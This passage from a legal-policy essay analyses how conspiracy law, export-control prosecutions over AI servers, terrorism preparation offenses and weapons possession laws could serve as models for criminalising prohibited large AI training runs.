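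If police seized the chips before the developer received them, the run would be impossible for the time being, but the conspiracy would not necessarily end. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), officers in Nevada stopped a truck full of drugs and, with the drivers' help, took it to a shopping mall in Idaho, where two men came to collect it. The men argued that they could not have joined a conspiracy that the police had already defeated. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because people who agree to commit a crime remain dangerous even if this particular attempt can no longer succeed. For the same reason, an engineer who joined a forbidden project a week after customs officers secretly seized its chips could be guilty of conspiracy.

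To withdraw from a conspiracy, a person normally has to do something inconsistent with the plan, such as telling the other conspirators or informing the police. Merely ceasing to take part is not enough, as the Supreme Court explained in *Smith v. United States* (2013). Calvin Smith had spent the last six years of a Washington drug conspiracy in prison for another crime. He argued that the prosecution had to prove he had not withdrawn early enough for the statute of limitations to bar the charges. The Court unanimously put the burden of proving withdrawal on him.

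Withdrawal also has limited effects under federal law. It protects a person from liability for what the others do afterward and starts the limitation period, which is usually five years. It is not a defense to the conspiracy charge itself, unless the person leaves a section 371 conspiracy before anyone commits an overt act. The Model Penal Code gives a full defense only to someone who voluntarily prevents the conspiracy from succeeding. An engineer who agreed to help with a forbidden run, had doubts and quietly found another job might therefore remain liable under both federal law and the Code. Reporting the plan would be safer under the Code if the report stopped the run, but in federal court the engineer would depend on the prosecutor's goodwill.

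### Talk, minor players and Katyal's defense

Lawyers have long criticized the law of conspiracy. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949), called it "elastic, sprawling and pervasive". The legal scholar Phillip Johnson argued in *The Unnecessary Crime of Conspiracy* (1973) that the law of attempt and other ordinary rules could serve its useful purposes. One objection is that it comes close to punishing talk. Researchers constantly speculate about larger models, and if one of them then asks a supplier for a price, a suspicious prosecutor could treat the conversation as an agreement and the inquiry as an overt act.

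Another objection is that conspiracy law can be too harsh on people with small parts in a large scheme. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator can be guilty of crimes that other members commit, if those crimes were foreseeable and furthered the plan. A technician who knowingly agreed to maintain the network for a forbidden run could face the same charges as the chief executive who ordered it. Federal prosecutors can also usually obtain separate sentences for a conspiracy and the crime it produced, whereas a defendant who completes a crime isn't punished separately for attempting it.

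Neal Katyal, a law professor who later became acting U.S. solicitor general, answered the critics in *Conspiracy Theory* (2003). He drew on psychological research showing that groups tend to take more extreme positions than their members would alone and that loyalty makes it hard to back out. Groups can also divide up the work. Conspiracy law makes forming such a group riskier and gives its members a reason to inform on each other, since a junior member facing a long sentence can trade information for leniency. Leaders who expect this have to share less with their subordinates, which makes the group less efficient.

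Much of Katyal's argument fits a large training run. An organization needs people to buy hardware, run the cluster, prepare data and design the model, and each new recruit makes a secret project riskier. The argument is weaker for an AI developer that replaces most of those people with AI agents, because fewer people might inform. It also doesn't fully answer the complaint about minor players, since a sentence severe enough to make a technician cooperate with prosecutors may be out of proportion to what the technician did. Requiring a substantial overt act and capping the sentence for people who only assisted would meet some of the criticism while still allowing early intervention.

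### Prosecutions over AI servers

American prosecutors already bring conspiracy charges against people who acquire AI chips, but the charges are for exporting the chips. The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to willfully violate this requirement, or to attempt or conspire to do so, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The statute's conspiracy clause doesn't mention an overt act, so under the reasoning in *Whitfield* prosecutors probably don't have to prove one.

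In the largest case, the government charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the indictment in March 2026, each faced three counts of conspiracy: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods, and to defraud the United States. The last two carry up to five years in prison each. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025.

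The evidence of knowledge comes largely from messages. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and their partners, none of whom had a license, discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from the manufacturer's compliance team and the authorities. Someone who writes such messages can hardly claim to have believed the servers would stay in Southeast Asia.

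All three original counts were for conspiracy, although prosecutors say hundreds of servers had already reached China. They probably chose conspiracy partly because it lets them present years of dealings as a single crime, without proving which defendant was responsible for which shipment.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The indictment also accused him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection. His plea agreement is the kind of bargain Katyal had in mind. It requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), which puts his sentencing in September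 2027.

Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and has not yet stood trial. Chang is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Under American law a company can be liable for crimes that its employees commit partly for its benefit, but prosecutors describe the defendants as deceiving Supermicro's compliance staff.

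On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology company near Los Angeles called EarthMade Computer. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, lists the charges as conspiracy to violate export-control laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years and the smuggling count up to 10. The agreement itself is enough for the money-laundering conspiracy count under *Whitfield*, in which the Court interpreted the same statute.

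Much of the evidence against Lui appears to be financial. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Kovar reports that in one transaction Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and arranged their shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and that a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official they had gone to a buyer in China. That statement is stronger evidence of where the servers went than of what Lui knew when he ordered them. Prosecutors rely partly on allegedly false documents that he and others submitted about the buyers and destinations to show what he knew. These are allegations, and there has been no verdict.

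A conspiracy charge can cover several people and conduct that predates any purchase. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, of conspiring to send servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice says the conspiracy began around May 2023, about five months before English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. If prosecutors can prove that agreement, the purchase order is an overt act in a crime that had already begun.

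A licensed seller can also be a defendant. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced the arrest of four people in a Tampa case about exports of Nvidia chips. One of them, Brian Raymond, owned a distributor licensed to sell those chips, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors allege that he joined the export scheme, which goes well beyond selling to a customer whose plans he suspected.

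Payments can reveal who the real buyer is. In a 2025 complaint against Geng and Yang, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that their company, ALX Solutions, had received no money from the firms to which it supposedly exported goods, but many payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. In a case about AI training, investigators could likewise check whether the person paying for a cluster is the customer the developer claims to serve.

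### A crime that did not depend on the training

At the price that Scher and colleagues use, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under two days. The crime in the Super Micro case is exporting the servers without a license, or agreeing to do so, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in China planned a training run of that size. It would be the same crime if the buyer wanted the servers for weather forecasts. The defendants' intent matters, but it concerns the destination and the missing license, which are much easier to prove than plans to train a model.

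In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Two other defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which it describes as having both civilian and military uses. According to The Wire China, many of the chips were a model that the government had decided to let companies ship to China by the time the department announced the case. The sales still lacked a license when they took place, although the policy change may make them seem less harmful. People who had agreed to exceed a compute threshold could be in a similar position if officials later raised it.

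These cases are therefore good evidence that prosecutors can trace large purchases of accelerators and prove that several people worked together. It is much less clear from them whether a jury would convict over chips that stayed in a lawful data center, where the only wrong was an agreement about what to train. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five cases, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. A country could make chip cases easier to prove by making an unlicensed transfer a crime whatever the buyer intends, as export law does. Taiwan, which has its own export rules, brought indictments over AI servers in August 2026.

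### Guidance on chips for training

One part of American export policy does depend on what the chips will train. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control agency published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It concerns AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and training for parties with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If the people involved have "knowledge" that a model will serve one of those ends, they may need a license to:

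- export or transfer advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign data center company, that will use them to train models for such parties
- transfer chips that a data center company already holds to someone who will use them for that training, which includes a change in how the chips are used
- provide support, or perform any contract, service or employment, that may assist the training, if they are US persons.

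The last item goes beyond hardware and could cover an American engineer who helps run the cluster. There is no minimum number of FLOP. The footnote defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model and optimizing it, so coverage depends on the model's purpose rather than its size.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement. This standard is broader than the intent that conspiracy requires. A foreign data center company that ignored obvious warnings might face a civil penalty, but a criminal conviction would require proof that it acted willfully. The agency can also put foreign companies on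 its trade blacklist, the Entity List, even if they broke no rule.

The statement is guidance rather than a new regulation, but it makes ignorance harder to claim. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that it gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement for goods they could otherwise ship freely. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, thinks it puts data center companies on notice about their Chinese customers and may let the agency impute knowledge to them. Imputed knowledge could be enough in a civil case, but a criminal jury would still need evidence about the particular defendant. A general warning that some customers may be training military models does not show that a seller knew a specific customer was doing so. None of the prosecutions described above depends on the guidance.

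The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the statement as adopted. Commerce has since turned to a simpler rule. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 it announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Once such a rule is in force, prosecutors in a case like Lui's may not have to trace the servers to China, because sending them to Malaysia without a license would itself be a violation.

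## Preparation offenses in terrorism law

A founder who orders AI chips for a prohibited training run and tells nobody why may be guilty of neither attempt nor conspiracy, because the order probably comes too early to be an attempt and conspiracy requires a second person. Legislatures concerned about lone bombers faced the same gap, and several closed it by making preparation for terrorism a crime in itself.

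### Any preparation, if the intent is proved

Section 5 of the United Kingdom's *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it a crime for a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, to engage in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention." The maximum sentence is life in prison.

The government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* point to another gap in the older offenses, which both require a specific planned offense rather than a general wish to commit terrorism. Under section 5, prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant had a particular attack in mind. The notes give the example of someone who has the necessary intention and has items that could be used for terrorism, though not immediately.

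The conduct in a preparation offense can be almost anything, including buying a train ticket, so the prosecution's case depends on the intent. Police value the offense mainly for its timing. Lowe points out in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* that they can consider arresting a suspect who is still preparing, which serves their first aim of preventing the attack.

Prosecutors use section 5 sparingly. According to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026), 12 of the people arrested in Great Britain in 2025 had been charged under it by early February 2026. Courts in England and Wales convicted seven people in 2025 whose most serious offense was under section 5. Across all terrorism-related trials that year, 62 of 67 defendants were convicted, and none of the five acquittals was on a section 5 charge.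 This high conviction rate suggests that prosecutors can prove intent at this early stage when they have good evidence of it, but it doesn't show that the offense is well drawn, since they may bring only their strongest cases.

Many more people can be charged when an offense doesn't depend on intent. The same figures include 404 people charged under section 13 of the Terrorism Act 2000 after the government banned the protest group Palestine Action. Section 13 covers displaying an article that suggests support for a banned organization, and the UK Supreme Court held in 2022 that it is a strict liability offense. The comparison is imperfect because many of those people were deliberately defying the ban at organized protests.

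### Possession that looks suspicious

Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to possess any article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that it is held for a purpose connected with terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. As the section is worded, prosecutors need to prove only the suspicious circumstances, and the defendant then has to show an innocent purpose.

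The Court of Appeal narrowed section 57 in *R v Zafar* (2008). Several young men had extremist literature and messages on computer drives and discs, and prosecutors alleged that they planned to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan. The court held that there must be a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism, according to the New Law Journal's *R v Zafar and Others, R v K* (2008). It read section 57 to require a reasonable suspicion that the defendant *intends the article to be used* for committing, preparing or instigating terrorism. A connection with the trip to Pakistan was not enough. The literature might have qualified if the men had meant to use it to incite each other to fight, but the trial judge had not told the jury to decide that, so the court quashed the convictions. The court saw no such difficulty with a bomb ingredient, whose use is plain from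 the item itself.

The connection can be direct even if the defendant has no date in mind. Police who were investigating Omar Altimimi for money laundering found computers in Bolton with instructions for making detonators and a nail bomb. Prosecutors described him as a "sleeper" who kept the files until he or others thought it was time to use them, and he was sentenced to nine years in prison. In *Altimimi, R. v* (2008), the Court of Appeal refused him leave to appeal, reasoning that a jury that accepted the prosecution's account must also have suspected that he intended the files to be used.

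Section 58 is stricter on defendants than section 57, under which their purpose matters. It covers collecting, possessing or viewing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. The House of Lords confirmed this in 2009 in *Regina v G; Regina v J*, holding that the prosecution had to prove only that a defendant had the material and knew what it contained. G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had collected material and drawn up plans to bomb a local army center, and said he had done it to upset the prison officers. J had digital files on terrorist training. Defendants could still argue that they had a reasonable excuse, but the Lords held that neither G's wish to upset the officers nor his illness was one.

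In *AY, R. v* (2010), the Court of Appeal described the limits that keep section 58 from covering every chemistry book. The information must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". A defendant may also explain what the material was for, as a researcher or a bomb disposal expert could. If the explanation is false or unreasonable, the prosecution can defeat it without proving the defendant's real purpose.

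Section 58 would be a poor template for a law on AI training. Nearly all training code has general uses, so a copy of section 58 would either cover very little or criminalize most machine-learning engineers. A similar offense could sensibly cover software written to hide a training run from inspectors, with an exception for people who test the inspectors' systems.

### Who must prove the innocent explanation

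A reverse burden requires the accused to prove an innocent explanation, or at least to raise evidence of one. Which of these the rule requires can decide a case. Suppose the jury finds it exactly as likely as not that the chips were for a lawful business. If the defendant must prove that explanation, the jury will convict. If the defendant only has to raise evidence of it, the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the jury must acquit.

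Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* provides a defense that the accused must "prove", but under section 118 the accused need only raise evidence for it. In *Zafar* the prosecution accepted that each defendant had raised such evidence and that it then had to prove the terrorist purpose in full.

Section 118 does not apply to section 11, which makes membership of a banned organization a crime. Section 11 allows a defense if the accused joined before the ban and has taken no part since, but it requires the accused to "prove" this. In 2004, in an appeal heard together with *Sheldrake v DPP*, the House of Lords held by three to two that "prove" required the accused only to produce evidence of the defense. The majority relied on the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. Otherwise the section could have led to the conviction of people who had done nothing blameworthy.

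Sheldrake himself, who had been drunk in charge of a car, lost his case. He could escape conviction only by proving that he was not likely to drive while over the limit. The Lords left that full burden in place because drunk drivers are a serious danger and a person in charge of a car is well placed to show what he was going to do.

Glover (2006), in *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, offers a reason for treating the two defendants differently, although the Lords did not rely on it. People who choose to take part in a lawful but dangerous activity, such as driving or running a factory, can be taken to have accepted a heavier burden as a condition of taking part. Glover argues that courts should normally presume that a full reverse burden is justified for offenses of this kind. He cites a health and safety case in which the court noted that the defendant had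 chosen to run a business and was in control of the risk. He also cites a trademark case in which the maximum sentence was ten years.

Operating a large cluster under a licensing system would fit this description better than belonging to a banned group does. The owner has chosen a regulated business, knows what the machines are doing and can keep logs. Requiring the owner to prove that it had a license, or that a run had approval, would be reasonable because a document settles the matter. It would be much harsher to make the owner prove that it had no plan to train a larger model next year, since even an honest company may have no evidence that it never made such a plan. Glover's argument also weakens as the penalty rises, and it doesn't apply to somebody who bought chips before the licensing system existed.

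A version of section 57 for chips, with section 118 attached, would be less drastic than it appears. In the earlier invented example, an owner with two independent warning signs had a 24% probability of guilt, which might well be enough for reasonable suspicion. But almost any owner could produce a customer list or a business plan, and the prosecutor would then have to prove the forbidden purpose anyway. The offense would mainly help prosecutors against owners who offered no explanation.

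*Zafar* would narrow it further. Suppose a company rents out 500 accelerators to ordinary customers and saves the income to pay for a forbidden run on different hardware. The rented chips are connected to the run as the trip to Pakistan was to the fighting, and on the court's reading that connection is too indirect.

### Plans without a target

Australia's Criminal Code has a similar pair of offenses. Section 101.6 covers any act in preparation for, or planning, a terrorist act, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Section 101.4 covers possessing a thing connected with preparation for a terrorist act, with a maximum of 15 years if the defendant knew of the connection and 10 years if they were reckless about it. Both offenses apply even if no attack happens and no specific attack was planned. A person charged under section 101.4 can raise evidence that they did not intend the thing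 to help with terrorism.

The leading case concerns Faheem Khalid Lodhi, a Sydney architect. In October 2003 he used an invented business name to ask a chemical company for a price list that included materials for explosives. He also obtained maps of the electricity grid and had notes in Urdu on making poisons and bombs. He had not settled on a target or a method. In 2006 the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that Parliament had meant to cover people who had not yet decided exactly what they would do. A jury convicted Lodhi on three counts that year, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years for the inquiry about chemicals.

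The Lodhi case is the closest of these precedents to a chip purchase, because Lodhi had bought nothing from the supplier. A developer who used a false name to ask for a quote on 1,000 H100s would have gone about as far. But the notes and maps made Lodhi's inquiry sinister, and prosecutors would need something equally revealing from the developer's files.

### Firm resolve in Germany and a deleted verb in France

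Section 89a of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2009, covers preparing a serious act of violence that endangers the state. It carries a sentence of six months to ten years in prison. Unlike section 5, it lists preparatory acts, including training with weapons or explosives, obtaining them, and obtaining or storing things essential for making them.

On May 8, 2014, in case 3 StR 243/13, the Federal Court of Justice considered the conviction of a man who had tried to make a bomb. His lawyers argued that section 89a was unconstitutional. The court upheld the section but interpreted its mental element strictly. German law often treats a person as intending a result if they foresee it as possible and accept it. The court held that this is not enough for section 89a, because the acts it lists can be far removed from any violence and may look harmless. The defendant must be firmly resolved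 to carry out the later attack, even if the time, place and victims are still undecided. The court sent the case back because the trial judges had not properly established this resolve.

A sleeper like Altimimi might therefore be harder to convict in Germany. He would count as resolved if he was waiting for an order he had already decided to obey, but not if he was keeping the files while he made up his mind.

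Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to extend section 89a to people who plan to attack with everyday objects such as a knife or a car, and a government bill followed. The change makes proof of firm resolve more important, because owning a car does not suggest that someone is planning an attack.

France requires more conduct. Article 421-2-6 of its Penal Code, a 2014 provision on lone terrorists, applies only if the defendant held, sought, obtained or made objects that could endanger others and also committed at least one other listed act, such as scouting a location or training with weapons. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

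In decision 2017-625 QPC, France's Constitutional Council struck the word for "seeking" from the provision, reasoning that merely looking for a dangerous object does not show a will to prepare an attack. It upheld the rest on the condition that judges establish terrorist intent from evidence other than the preparatory acts, which must then corroborate that intent.

Lodhi was sentenced to 20 years in Australia for requesting a price list, but that request could not have served as the dangerous-object part of the French offense. Under a similar rule on chips, a developer's request for a quote wouldn't qualify either. Once the chips arrived, the prosecutor would still need to prove the second act and, separately, the plan. This rule resembles the strict reading of the American substantial-step test in requiring evidence from both documents and conduct.

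### Material support in the United States

Federal prosecutors can often use 18 U.S.C. 2339A to charge preparation for terrorism, which Congress has not made a general offense. The statute covers anyone who provides material support or resources "knowing or intending" that they will be used to prepare or carry out any of a list of mostly violent federal crimes. Support includes money, equipment, training and personnel, and the personnel can be the defendant himself. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies.

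In *Beyond Conspiracy?* (2007), the law professor Robert Chesney asked how early prosecutors could use section 2339A to charge a suspect who had no link to a designated foreign terrorist organization. A different support statute covers suspects who have such a link. Section 2339A applies to support for preparation, and attempting or conspiring to provide that support is also a crime, so liability can begin several steps before an attack. According to Chesney, charging earlier lowers the risk of missing a real attacker, but prosecutors then have less evidence and a greater chance of convicting someone harmless.

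The case of Hamid Hayat shows the danger of prosecuting preparation. A California jury convicted him in 2006 of providing himself as material support for terrorism by attending a training camp in Pakistan, and he was sentenced to 24 years in prison. Prosecutors relied heavily on his confused confession and on evidence of his attitudes. A federal judge threw out the convictions in 2019 because Hayat's lawyer had represented him poorly, and the government dropped the case the next year.

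The most important word in section 2339A for chips is "knowing", because knowledge alone is usually not enough to make a seller a conspirator. If Congress added forbidden training runs to the list of crimes in section 2339A, or passed a similar section for them, a cloud company that knew of a planned run and supplied the cluster could be guilty even if it would have preferred the customer to obey the law.

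### From terrorism to people smuggling

The British government has already extended this approach beyond terrorism. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 created offenses aimed at gangs that carry migrants across the English Channel in small boats, and ministers compared its powers to those in counterterrorism law. It is now a crime to supply or handle an article, such as an outboard motor, while knowing or suspecting that someone will use it in connection with illegal entry or with helping people to enter illegally. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Another offense, similar to section 58, covers collecting information useful for organizing such a journey and carries a maximum sentence of 5 years.

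While the bill was before Parliament, the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that the offenses could catch innocent conduct, including by people with no role in smuggling. Tide tables and weather forecasts are useful for crossing the Channel, but also for sailing and fishing. The Act exempts certain articles, including food, drink and medicine, and provides a defense of reasonable excuse that can cover rescuers and charities. Those protections help most people who have a good explanation, but they may have to give it after their arrest.

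These offenses are a closer parallel to a chip law than the terrorism statutes are. They target breaches of immigration rules, although the government justifies them largely by pointing to deaths at sea. Boats and engines, like chips, are ordinary goods. A legislature that wanted to apply this model to training runs would have a recent precedent and would probably face the same criticism.

The mental element would matter most to suppliers. Suspicion is a much lower standard than the knowledge that section 2339A requires, and cloud companies could suspect many customers of planning larger runs than they admit. A cautious company would turn away anyone with an unusual order, including the investment fund that hides its cluster from its rivals.

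### Earlier acts and stricter intent

| Offense | Conduct | What prosecutors must prove about the defendant's mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2006 Act, section 5 | Any preparation | Intention to commit or assist terrorism, though not a particular attack | Life |
| UK, 2000 Act, section 57 | Possessing an article | A reasonable suspicion of intended terrorist use, or the purpose itself once the defendant raises evidence | 15 years |
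| UK, 2000 Act, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing information | Knowledge of what the information is | 15 years |
| Australia, section 101.6 | Any preparation or planning | Intention to prepare for terrorism, with no target needed | Life |
| Australia, section 101.4 | Possessing a connected thing | Knowledge of the connection, or recklessness for the lesser offense | 15 or 10 years |
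| Germany, section 89a | Listed acts | Firm resolve to carry out an attack | 10 years |
| France, article 421-2-6 | Holding, obtaining or making dangerous objects, plus another listed act | Intention, shown by evidence beyond those acts | 10 years |
| US, section 2339A | Providing support or resources | Knowledge or intention that they will be used for a listed crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |

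Courts have tended to require more proof of intent the further the punishable act is from the attack. The German and French decisions are the clearest examples, and *Zafar* also supports this pattern. Section 58 is an exception because a person can commit the offense at a very early stage and without any terrorist purpose.

The outcomes of these cases seem to depend more on how innocent the conduct looks than on how early it comes. A bomb manual has few ordinary uses, so the Lords were willing to convict its owner unless he had a good excuse. Hard drives, household chemicals and cars have many, and judges have usually required stronger proof of what their owners meant to do. Accelerators also have many ordinary uses. On this pattern, a court would probably accept an offense of preparing a forbidden run, but only if the prosecutor used evidence other than the chips to prove that the defendant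 had firmly decided to carry it out.

Courts have been much less strict about the details of the plan. In England, Australia and Germany, a person who has decided to commit terrorism can be guilty without having chosen a time or place.

### When the target is a compute limit

That flexibility does not carry over to a ban on large training runs. A plan to blow up a building is criminal whichever building is chosen, but a plan to train a large model may be legal, depending on the size of the run. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, would allow an approved four-week run on a thousand H100s (about 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP) but not a five-week run (about 1.2 × 10^24). A developer who has not chosen between the two does not yet have criminal intent. A prosecutor could therefore leave other details of the plan open but would have to prove that the developer intended a run over the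 limit.

Some plans would be criminal even without an exact compute figure. A developer who knows the limit and has decided to use 100,000 H100s for at least a month intends to exceed it about a hundredfold, whatever the final settings are. A preparation offense would work better against plans like this one than against plans near the threshold. Drafters could therefore restrict the offense to preparation for runs well above the limit, perhaps ten times it, and leave smaller excesses to the law of attempt.

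Under a capability ban, the gap between general and specific intent would be narrower. A developer who has resolved to build a superintelligence would have a forbidden aim whichever method they chose, much as Lodhi did. It would be difficult to show that the developer is serious, because people at AI companies routinely talk about building superintelligence.

The case for punishing preparation so severely is also weaker when the planned crime is exceeding a numerical limit. A terrorist attack is meant to kill or terrify people, whereas most training runs slightly above 10^24 FLOP would probably hurt nobody. A supporter of the ban would answer that one bad run could be worse than any bombing, which may justify early intervention but is a poor reason to give a life sentence to someone who ordered chips for a run twice the permitted size. A maximum sentence closer to the ten years in Germany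 and France, or well below that for runs near the limit, would be easier to defend.

A preparation offense would have a fairly narrow practical effect. It would cover the founder who works alone, and it would let the police make an arrest when the chips are ordered instead of waiting for a working cluster. It would not make intent any easier to prove. If investigators have only the purchase orders, a court following the German or French approach would acquit, and an English jury applying a copy of section 5 should do the same.

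## Possession and precursor offenses in weapons law

A preparation offense lets the police act early, but prosecutors still have to prove what the owner of the chips meant to do. Weapons law often reduces what they must prove by making possession itself a crime. The size of that reduction depends largely on what other uses the item has. An atomic bomb has no legitimate private use, so the owner's plans hardly matter. Industrial chemicals, cold medicine and software have ordinary uses, so prosecutors usually still have to prove something about the owner's plans.

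### Bombs and reactors

Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess or help develop an atomic weapon, except in the government's own weapons work. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the person wanted it for. The definition already covers purpose, since a device counts as an atomic weapon only if its "principal purpose" is to be a weapon or to help develop one. The penalty clause sets the same sentence for attempt and conspiracy as for the completed crime.

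In their summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar describe its 20-year maximum penalty as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law has several nuclear offenses to compare it with.

| Offense | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Developing, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| Possessing or using nuclear material in a way likely to kill, injure or do serious damage | Up to 20 years, or life in some cases involving death or serious injury |
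| Supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program | Up to 20 years |
| Having a reactor without a license | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim was to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Other willful violations of the Atomic Energy Act | Up to 2 years, or 20 with the same aims |

The comparison fails for the main offense, building a nuclear bomb, because its minimum sentence in the U.S. Code is five years longer than the bill's 20-year maximum. The bill's maximum does match the ordinary maximum for misusing nuclear material (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) and the maximum for supporting a terrorist power's weapons program (OpenJurist, *18 USC 832*). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the 20 years would apply "in some cases", so the penalty may be lower for some violations.

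The rule on reactors is a better model for chips than the rule on bombs. Under section 2131 of Title 42, nobody in the United States may build, acquire, possess or use a "utilization or production facility" without a license. The term covers reactors and plants that make or separate plutonium and enriched uranium. Congress banned the weapon but licensed the machines that could make its fuel, because those machines also generate electricity. A prosecutor must prove that the owner willfully went without a license, but doesn't have to prove what the owner planned to do with the facility unless seeking a heavier sentence. Attempting or conspiring to break the licensing rule is also a crime, so a person could be guilty before the reactor exists.

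The bill's sponsors want their new department to review plans for models. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system. A data center license would come earlier, when the owner may not have designed any model.

### The general-purpose criterion

Thiodiglycol, a liquid manufacturers use in ink and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. A treaty that banned every such chemical would block ordinary industrial uses, while one that banned only a list of known poisons would miss new ones.

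The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers dual-use chemicals through its general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The U.S. Code adopts the same rule, exempting chemicals meant for a lawful purpose only "as long as the type and quantity is consistent with such a purpose." An ink company can keep the thiodiglycol it needs to make ink, but if it holds ten years' supply and has no ink factory, the quantity casts doubt on its claim that the chemical is for ink.

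Section 229 of Title 18 makes it a crime to develop, acquire, stockpile or possess a chemical weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. The sentence can be any number of years, up to life. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §229F*, a toxic chemical is anything whose chemical action can kill people or animals or harm them, even temporarily. That definition is broad enough to include most household cleaning products.

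The broad definition of a chemical weapon became a problem in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the powder, but once burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

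All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse, though for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, wrote that no ordinary speaker would call Bond's conduct chemical warfare. He would not assume that Congress meant to turn local assaults into federal weapons crimes without saying so clearly. Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, but would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her.

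Prosecutors can still use the statute for more serious conduct after *Bond*. The Ninth Circuit later upheld the conviction of Todd Fries, whose homemade chlorine devices had forced the evacuation of part of a Tucson neighborhood. But a similar definition for computing hardware would run into the same difficulty. If every processor that can train a model were a prohibited device unless its owner had a permitted purpose, a teenager's gaming computer would be legal only under that exception. The reasoning about local crime would matter less in a chip case, because the trade in accelerators is national and international, but a judge might still find the definition too broad. A floor such as the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose would exclude household computers from the law altogether.

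### How many chips fit a purpose

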